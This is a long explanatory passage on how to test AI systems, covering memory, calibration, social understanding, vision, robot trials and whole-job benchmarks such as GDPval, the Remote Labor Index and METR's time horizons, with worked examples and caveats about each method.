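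*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory of long chat histories and can be used with or without outside notes. Some of its 500 questions are about facts that changed, such as a user's gym day moving from Tuesday to Thursday, and others have no answer in the history. The chat assistants of 2024 were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember facts over many conversations, but assistants have changed a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date. A firm can write similar questions about its own customers' conversations.

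ARC-AGI-3 happens to provide a more recent test of notes. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model chooses what to write down after each move and has to continue from those notes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed greatly:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
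|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, the model did almost perfectly at every setting, so it could clearly understand the games. Most of its failures in the standard harness probably came from writing poor notes or using them poorly. This matters for jobs that take a model several days, because its notes may be all it keeps from one session to the next.

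The choice of harness had already caused a dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the test with its own software, which kept the reasoning, and announced a score above the 30% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard harness as a fair comparison without special settings for any company. ARC Prize's human players could remember their last move and what they had been thinking, so preserving a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer. But comparing how well different models keep notes requires the same bare harness for all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

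To test memory in the weights, an experimenter has to train the model on new facts and then question it without the training text. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models could then say who Hawthorne was, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. Models don't have this trouble when the statement is in the prompt. Memory in the weights and memory for the prompt therefore need separate tests, even for the same fact.

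Few buyers can retrain a model, so tests of this kind are mainly for developers and for firms that adapt open models. The tests should also check facts that the training was not supposed to change. Romero and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model, or making it forget something, usually changed more than intended, and standard benchmarks missed the side effects.

The main threat to all these tests is that the model may get the answer from somewhere else, such as a web search or its original training data. Using invented facts prevents much of this. The tester should also ask each question with and without the notes, always in a new conversation. If the score stays the same without the notes, the test was not measuring the use of notes.

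### Self-assessment

A model that reliably flags answers that may be wrong is much safer to use than an equally accurate one that doesn't, because people can check the doubtful answers. The basic test is of calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose that models A and B answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A is 80% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 40% confident in the other five, of which two are right. Model B is 90% confident in all ten. To compute the expected calibration error, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

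$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Here n is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its error is 0. Model B's answers all fall in one group, so its error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

A third model that got six right and said "60%" every time would also have an error of 0 on this measure, although its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The score is 0.20 for model A, 0.24 for the model that always says 60%, and 0.33 for model B.

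The tester can also let the model decline. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect this from answering:

$$p - k(1 - p), \quad \text{which is positive only if } p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Model A answers the five questions it rated at 80% and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model B answers all ten and scores 6 − 12 = −6.

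| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 6 | 6 |
| Stated confidence | 80% on five, 40% on five | 90% on all |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 and the option to decline | 1 | −6 |

On an ordinary exam, model A would lose two marks by declining the five doubtful questions, since it gets two of them right by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such marking trains models to guess when they are unsure. They want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions, so that a model can decide how sure it needs to be before answering.

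Ten questions can show the arithmetic but are far too few for a real test. Even a perfectly calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of five answers will get exactly four right only 41% of the time. A tester needs hundreds of questions, with plenty at each level of confidence.

A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with how it behaves. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon suggests inferring confidence from bets instead. For example, a test might ask a model for the length of a minor river, with 1 point for a correct answer and none for declining. If the model answers when a mistake loses 1 point but declines when a mistake loses 3, its confidence is between 50% and 75%. This assumes that the model is trying to maximise its expected points, so a risk-averse model may look less confident than it is. If the bets and the stated confidence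 differ, the bets are probably the better guide to what the model will do.

The best-known test that rewards declining to answer is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. It has 6,000 factual questions and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the score runs from −100 to 100. At launch, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, though they could have declined to answer. But the score also rises with knowledge. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right scores 80 without showing any awareness of its limits. Comparing models on self-assessment therefore requires looking separately at accuracy, the share of questions declined, and how often each model was wrong when it answered.

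### Social understanding

Developmental psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold beliefs the child knows to be false. In one version, a bag contains popcorn but its label says chocolate. Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The psychologist asks the child what Sam thinks is in the bag. Most children of about five correctly say chocolate, while younger children tend to say popcorn.

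Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task had eight versions. In some, Sam's belief was true, for example because Sam had looked inside, and in others the contents and the label swapped places. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Kosinski took this as a sign that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of training on language.

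Tomer Ullman reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), a reply to an early version of Kosinski's paper. Ullman changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label. It made similar mistakes in other altered stories. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a system that understood what people can see would not fail in this way.

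Ullman's evidence is convincing for GPT-3.5 but not conclusive for GPT-4, which Kosinski tested with stricter scoring and controls for this sort of shortcut. A wrong answer on the transparent bag is also ambiguous, since the model may have overlooked the word "transparent". The tester can first ask whether Sam can see into the bag. If the model says yes and still expects Sam to believe the label, the problem is in its reasoning about beliefs. Both papers tested models that are long out of date. Their stories have been public for years, so a high score on them now means little. A tester should write new stories, alter them in several ways, and have people answer the altered versions too.

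Even good answers about Sam may not show that a model can deal with people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, distinguish predicting what someone will do from acting on the prediction. They had models play simple games, such as rock-paper-scissors, against partners with very simple habits. Some open models predicted their partner's behaviour well but did not choose the moves that would exploit it, a failure that questions about stories alone would not have revealed.

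Live tests with people are more realistic. Romero and colleagues summarise a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI systems were up to three times as persuasive as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. This is an impressive social skill, but a persuasive message may work on most listeners without any insight into a particular one. A tester could check for such insight by showing messages that the model wrote for one person to someone else. If they work equally well, the model's understanding of the individual contributed little.

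A clinic that wants a model to talk to patients could test it with a role play. The tester privately tells an actor to play a patient who thinks the clinic is still at its old address. The actor asks only what time to arrive, but makes remarks about parking that hint at the mistake. A model with good social understanding might notice the hint and mention the new address. The clinic can score whether the actor would go to the right address, and can have its own receptionists take the same calls for comparison.

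### The Kaggle competition of 2026

In March 2026, Google DeepMind tried to fill some of the gaps by asking the public for new tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science contests. Entrants had a month to build benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition or executive functions (abilities such as planning, resisting an impulse and changing one's approach), and could try them on a range of leading models. The prizes came to $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five areas and four grand prizes of $25,000. Lothian (2026), who entered a test of executive functions, describes the competition's premise in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* as a complaint that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

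One winner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, by zxsimon and a partner. In its Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to change plans. In one game, a Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but added "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the Battle Games, the player has to discover which creatures do well against which opponents. A small Qwen model found a good match on its third turn but spent several more turns confirming that the others were worse. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

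These failures are informative because each points to a particular weakness, such as sticking with a failing plan. The scores need more caution. To save money, the software awards a win in the Farm Games as soon as the model changes to the right strategy, on the grounds that such models almost always go on to win. The human baseline also comes from only five people, which is too few. zxsimon admits that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the instructions change, and wonders whether the models always performed as well as they could.

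GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won a grand prize, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. That opinion piece is mainly about a different grand-prize winner, which users of the forum Hacker News accused of being obviously AI-generated. The accusation is little evidence about the other entries, and an AI-generated test could still be sound. But a prize doesn't show that a test measures what its name suggests, and entrants had only a month, which left little time to collect evidence that it does.

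The competition produced ideas and some working games, but not a set of finished tests. Google DeepMind has continued to look for tests this way. In November it offered another $50,000 for tasks that the leading models still fail, alongside its benchmark of easy questions, Humanity's First Exam (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Which test to use

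| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can it master something new? | Unfamiliar games without instructions, with a count of the moves needed | Training on similar games |
| Can it use a long prompt? | Questions that combine facts scattered through a document | Facts that stand out or that the model already knew |
| Can it continue work from notes? | The same task in a new session, with notes on and off | A harness that preserves more than the notes |
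| Has training taught it a fact? | Invented facts, asked about from both directions | Damage to other knowledge, which the test may miss |
| Does it know when it may be wrong? | Hundreds of questions with a stated penalty and the option to decline | High scores due to knowledge alone |
| Does it understand other people? | New false-belief stories with altered versions, then role play with people | Familiar stories, and persuasion that would work on anyone |

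## Choosing tests of vision, movement and physical work

Examiners take eyesight and a steady hand for granted, as they do common sense. Elliott notes that educational tests leave out sensory perception and control of movement, although many jobs need both. Psychologists do test movement in small children, for example with the motor part of the Bayley scales. Machines need such tests at every level. They also need more than one, because a machine can have one of these abilities without the others. Hernández-Orallo lists visual processing, handling things and navigation as separate abilities among his 14. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can find its way around a flat but can't pick up a sock, and a chatbot can describe a photo but can't move.

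### From labelling pictures to turning objects

For years the usual test of computer vision was to name what a photograph shows, such as a dog. A program can do that without locating the dog or predicting what it will do next, so newer tests include questions about positions and events, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate for someone sitting on the far side of the table. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 88% on a set of spatial tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. The gap was widest on questions about another viewpoint, where the best model tested was 51 points behind people, though stronger models have come out since.

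Some spatial tests come from child psychology. In the block-counting test of the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, children count all the blocks in a picture of a stack, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the rest. Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, generated about 80,000 such scenes and also asked simpler questions, such as how many columns or visible blocks each stack has. The best models often gave the right total but got the simpler questions wrong, whereas people's answers were consistent with each other. Rim and colleagues accept that a model may reach the total by a method that doesn't depend on the simpler answers. But a robot that has to take a box off a pallet must identify which boxes are holding up others, and a correct total alone would not show that it can.

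Mental rotation is the classic test of spatial ability. The test taker sees two drawings and decides whether they show the same object from different angles. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) recounts that people's response times increase almost linearly with the difference between the angles, as if they were turning the object in their heads. The paper describes the task as stringent for language models because continuous turning is hard to put into words. Its weakness is that a random guess is right half the time.

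Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RoTA-Bench*, removed the guessing by making the test taker do the turning. The model sees a solid object and a target silhouette, and turns the object in steps of 1, 5, 10 or 30 degrees until its own silhouette matches. It succeeds if the overlap reaches 0.90:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area covered by both silhouettes}}{\text{area covered by either silhouette}}$$

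If each silhouette covers 100 squares and they share 90, the overlap is only 90/110, or 0.82. They have to share about 95.

Twenty students did 20 tasks each and solved all 400. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 of the 100 test tasks, GPT-6 Astra 10 and Claude Opus 5 none. With 100 tasks, the difference between 17 and 10 could easily be chance. The researchers also wrote a program that tried every possible turn and chose the one that immediately gave the most overlap. It solved only 39 tasks, because reaching the right position sometimes means passing through worse matches. From the same position, students were more willing than GPT-5.6 Sol to accept a worse match to get closer to the right orientation.

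It is less clear what the models lack. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations of several image-processing networks and found that they capture the geometry of rotated figures. The part of a model that processes images may therefore contain information that the whole model fails to use. This is only a possibility, because the study tested stand-alone networks and not the models in *RoTA-Bench*.

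### Taking the image away

If the question is what colour the fire engine in the picture is, "red" is a good answer from someone who has not seen the picture. To find out how much of a score comes from the wording, the tester gives the same questions again with the images removed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with GPT-5.1, among other models:

| Benchmark | With images | Without images |
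|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76% | 48% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 66% | 44% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 62% | 44% |

Without the images, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing gets about half of those right. A model that scores 80% with the images would therefore keep about 63% of its accuracy by guessing.

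Asadi and colleagues also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, and the model could not see the X-rays, so the questions themselves must contain patterns that give away many of the answers.

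Video tests have the same fault. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that more than half the questions in the video benchmarks it examined could be answered without the video.

The wording of the control affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out and said nothing. A tester who asks for a guess will therefore miss some of the faulty questions, which a model can answer without the image. It also helps to record how often the model points out that there is no image. With no extra instructions, the leading models of the time described a nonexistent image in more than 60% of cases, which is alarming for any clinic where an upload might fail.

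Testers disagree about how many questions to remove after testing models without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. This is too strict, because if three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), and the rule would discard about half of a good test. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer each question eight times without the image and removed it only if they were right more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. This rule still removed 41% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. About half of the original questions were also saturated.

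It is better to write questions that pass the control from the start. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models got only 5–9% of the basic questions right without the image. Multiple-choice questions need particular care. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% without images on a test of volume, because the fixed layout of the options revealed the answers. A tester can also use the twin idea from the Winograd schemas and ask one question about two pictures. A plant manager could photograph a control panel once with the left valve open and once with the right valve open, ask which valve is open, and give credit only if the model gets both right.

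### Hidden food and other tests from animal research

Babies and parrots cannot read instructions, so researchers test their understanding through behaviour. For example, they test for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The researcher hides something attractive and watches where the baby or parrot looks for it.

The Animal-AI Environment, first released in 2019, brings such experiments into a computer game. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a walled arena in which the player, a person or a program, has to reach food and avoid harmful objects before time runs out. Researchers can add ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and other objects. In one task on object permanence, the software holds the player still while a green ball, the food, drops out of sight behind a blue wall. The player can then move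 and has to find the ball.

A program could pass a test of object permanence by heading for the last place it saw anything green, without representing that the ball still exists. A tester therefore needs many versions of the task, including some in which this trick fails. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes artificial players built to check such a set of tasks. Some of them, called "fraudsters", behave in sophisticated ways that only look like object permanence.

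The original test set has 900 tasks on abilities such as spatial reasoning, working memory and tool use. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, the competition built on it, kept these tasks secret. Developers could practise with the same arena and objects but could not train a program on the answers. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 AI systems with children aged six to ten. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at taking detours and finding hidden objects, and both groups did badly with tools.

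Those systems are long out of date, and the 900 tasks are now public. Anyone using the environment to test a current model should build new tasks, which the software makes fairly easy.

### Trials with real robots

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A tester comparing how well two policies put a mug on a coaster has to fix more than the instruction, because the task is easier if the handle faces the gripper, the light is even or the robot has time for a second try. The tester also has to decide what help people may give. If someone pushes the mug back within reach after every failed grasp, the result measures the robot and the helper together.

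*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a card for each of its fixed tasks, listing the instruction, objects, starting position, time limit, location and conditions for success. A run that an evaluator has to stop for safety counts as a failure. Each policy gets 25 attempts per task, which takes a lot of work but still leaves a wide margin of error. If a policy succeeds 20 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

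A policy's score also depends on how the test defines success. One policy in the study almost closed a laptop in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. It scored 80% for progress, which an engineer would find useful, and 28% for success, which would be more useful to a customer.

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because nobody can exactly reproduce another laboratory's lighting, camera angles and background, and even robots of the same model differ a little. A competition avoids this by bringing all the robots to one place, but it covers only a few tasks on a particular date. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets the conditions vary. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies one after the other in the same scene, and recorded which did better without knowing which was which. After 612 such comparisons,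 the resulting ranking was closer to the one from an exhaustive test than the usual method's ranking was. But a buyer can't learn from a ranking whether even the best policy is good enough.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale in September and October 2026, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They also recorded whether each attempt succeeded. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing things. The success rate fell from 31% on tasks that people rated 1–4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Surprisingly, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, general models with no special training for robots, got 11–12 percentage points further on average than specialised robot policies did on the same tasks.

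Robots do much better at jobs they have practised. Nguyen and colleagues also trained five policies on 100 demonstrations of each fixed task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. The best policy then succeeded 84% of the time on one type of arm and 94% on a two-armed robot, though no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot. A policy's success at one task was a poor predictor of its success at another. One policy opened a drawer every time but never put a marker pen in a holder, while another put the pen in 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

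A factory with one fixed workstation can reasonably rely on the results after training if they cover its task. The low figures are a better guide for a robot that has to help in unfamiliar homes. Evaluators chose the tasks, however, so 13% is not the share of all household jobs that robots can do.

### How far simulators can replace them

A simulator can repeat exactly the same scene thousands of times without anyone resetting it by hand, but simulated tests can still be too narrow. *APT* (2026) points out that LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, uses the same tasks and objects for training and testing. When researchers made small changes to the scenes and instructions, a leading policy averaged only 12.8%, according to *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026).

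Policies are improving so fast that simulated benchmarks soon become saturated. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) placed 44 policies and four benchmarks on one scale, linking the benchmarks through policies tested on more than one of them. The benchmarks that were hard at release were saturated 7 to 21 months later. On RoboDojo, the newest and hardest, the best score by a policy in their analysis doubled from 21% to 42% in four months. They forecast that it would be saturated around September 2027. That may happen sooner, because Claude Fable 5.2, which came out too late for the analysis, has already scored 65%.

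A simulated score is useful only if it predicts what a real robot will do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranked five policies in three simulators and on real robots. The average correlations between the simulated and real rankings were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are rough because, with only five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. Briefly training the policies further in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88, probably because they had got used to how things look there.

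Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the task. For picking things up, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between success in its simulator and in *RoboArena*'s real trials. *X2Real* (2026) also found 0.96 for general handling, but 0.84 once it included tasks that need precision, where a robot has less chance to recover from a bad first attempt.

Even a simulator that ranks policies correctly can misestimate how often they succeed. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7–14 points below real success, though comparisons between policies remained valid. Simulators are least reliable on safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule, for example by knocking something over. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, but their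 frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency in reality.

A laundry that wants a robot to fold towels could use a simulator to rule out the weakest candidates. It should then test the rest in its own building with its own towels, and count any accidents.

| Instrument | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images and video | Cheap tests of recognition and spatial relations | The wording may give away the answer |
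| Interactive rotation | Turning what the model sees into exact movements | Simple shapes and a single kind of movement |
| Animal-AI tasks | Basic physical understanding without language | Simple tricks can pass, and the original tasks are public |
| Trials on fixed tasks | Success at a known job | Few attempts, and results that may not carry over to another place |
| Blind paired trials | Ranking policies across many real settings | A ranking does not show whether any policy is good enough |
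| Simulators | Many repeatable attempts at low cost | Poor guide to precise work and to the frequency of accidents |

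## Choosing tests of whole tasks and jobs

A work sample tests a system on tasks from the job it would do, as when a laundry tries out a robot on its own towels. Examiners have tested people this way for over a century, and since 2025 AI researchers have built large tests of this kind for language models. Work samples are most useful when the tester knows what the system is for. However, whole tasks take so long to do and to grade that a test can include only a few, and the tester often can't tell from a bad result what went wrong.

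### Trade tests and licensing exams

In the First World War, the US Army needed to know which recruits could already work as cooks, mechanics or barbers. Ackerman recounts in *Abilities and skills* that psychologists tried background questions, written tests and practical trials, and that the trials worked best. An intelligence test could at most have predicted who would learn a trade quickly. Ackerman likewise wants to test what a machine can do now, because a robot arm has enormous potential but can't do any job without software to guide it.

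He argues for licensing exams because many of them test both facts and performance. Someone who writes down a Beethoven sonata from memory shows that they know the notes, but they have to play it to show that they can. To get a barber's licence in New York, candidates must cut hair, and the task list breaks the haircut into parts such as the sideburns and the nape of the neck. The distinction matters even more for a language model, which can describe a haircut perfectly but can't physically give one.

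Ackerman admits that licensing exams do little to distinguish among those who pass, because they are designed to separate competent candidates from incompetent ones and so measure most precisely around the pass mark. American airline pilots have to renew their certification periodically, and union agreements require that all their results be deleted except whether they passed. If two AI systems both pass an exam, a buyer needs a harder test to choose between them.

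Ackerman suggests building a test from critical incidents, the situations in which good and bad practitioners have differed most. An exam for pharmacists, for instance, could include a prescription that gives a four-year-old a normal adult dose.

In the German exam for manufacturing technicians, examiners can also ask candidates why they built something in a particular way. Most AI tests of whole tasks grade only the finished product.

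### The OECD's trial of occupational tests

Ackerman advised the OECD to find jobs that require a practical exam, have specialists group the tasks by the skills they need, and choose some tasks from each group. OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two small pilot studies of this idea. Experts rated whether AI could do 13 tasks from licensing and certification exams in six occupations, but the studies didn't test any AI systems. The experts thought AI was good at basic reasoning and at processing language, and weak at tasks that needed subtle judgement or intricate physical work.

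The experts also complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous and that it was hard to compare AI with people. This may be partly because examiners write for candidates trained in the occupation. A trained nurse who reads "help the patient to sit up" knows what to check first, but a computer scientist has to guess how many of those checks the machine must work out for itself.

The ratings predate the current generation of AI, and 13 tasks are too few to judge six occupations. Such ratings are still somewhat useful for physical work, where a direct trial requires a robot.

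### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest AI test based on whole tasks. It covers 44 computer-based occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. These are the ones that earn the most in total within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list and find out which international standards apply.

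Experts in the same occupation grade an answer by looking at the request and two or more unlabelled products, one of them made by a person, and deciding which is best. Each comparison takes over an hour. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's work for one person at an hour each.

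GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation. If a single legal task has a reliability of 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for five such tasks and 0.81 for ten. A law firm choosing between two similar models would want at least ten. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, so a lawyer would need about 70 hours to produce the human versions of ten tasks.

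A win or a loss also doesn't show why a model won or lost. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked the experts to justify their choices and sorted the reasons. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and check the layout, the squares disappeared. That and other improvements to the instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. Without the experts' reasons, a reader might have concluded that GPT-5 lost because it did not know the work.

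GDPval's tasks are more clearly defined than real work. The model gets all the information it needs at the start and never has to ask a client what they meant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request left out some of the context. GDPval also leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to people or using a company's own software. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compares GDPval and similar tests with a list of all work activities. GDPval covered the most activities, but only 47.8% of the list.

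### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The project took the freelancer 60 hours.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the index with GDPval and with APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law:

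| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts, drawing on their work | Experts, who made the tasks hard for models | Completed freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | Much more than the task needs | What the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare with a person's work | An AI judge applies a checklist | Experts compare with a person's work |
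| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In the same month, the best AI was as good as professionals on most tasks in one test but on only about ten of 240 projects in another. Task length is probably part of the reason, and so is the kind of product required. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects require things like video, 3D models and music, which AI handles less well than text.

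Ackerman had asked which tools a fair comparison between people and machines should allow, and in practice the choice made a difference too. In one of the index's harnesses, programs such as Photoshop did not run, so the models had to use weaker free alternatives. In the first round they also had only one hour for each project. The organisers later extended the time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only 4%, so the low scores weren't just a result of the time limit. Brand and Burnham thought at the time that the index would take the longest of the three to saturate, but much stronger models have come out since February.

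Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, runs a GDPval leaderboard on which the highest score on the public tasks is 79.9% (*The GDPval leaderboard*). That score may not be comparable with the earlier 74%, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties against one professional's version of each task. Both scores also treat all losses equally, whether the model's price quote had an ugly table or left out a zero.

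Old projects are a cheap source of realistic tasks. The index paid freelancers $41 on average for work that had cost the original clients about $600. An architect's office or a translation agency can make a test for free from its own archive, which has the client's request, the materials and the finished product for each project. It should choose projects it never published, since a model with web access might otherwise find the answer.

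### METR's time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report how often a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A time horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes.

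The tasks come from software engineering and AI research. METR pays people to do them, with a bonus for speed or success, and gives the same tasks to the models. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. People who give up or run out of time don't count, which can make a hard task look short. If one person finishes in three hours and three others are still stuck after eight, the task counts as three hours long.

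METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

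Suppose that a model tries 20 tasks of each of four lengths:

| Time the task takes a person | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5 of 20 | 25% |

The curve that fits these results has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.55. For example, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.55 × 2 = −1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is 0.33, the chance of success is 1/1.33, or 75%.

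Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. Solving the formula for t at an 80% success rate gives a task length of 42 minutes for this model. At 99%, it gives 44 seconds, but that estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve because it is far below the shortest task in the example. Another model with the same four-hour horizon but a β of 1.1 would have an 80% horizon of an hour and 40 minutes. Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it therefore needs the horizon at a higher success rate as well as the 50% horizon.

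GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of nearly two hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Going from two hours to 12 takes 2.6 doublings, so the horizon doubled about every four months between o3 and Opus 4.6. This figure is a little rough because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026.

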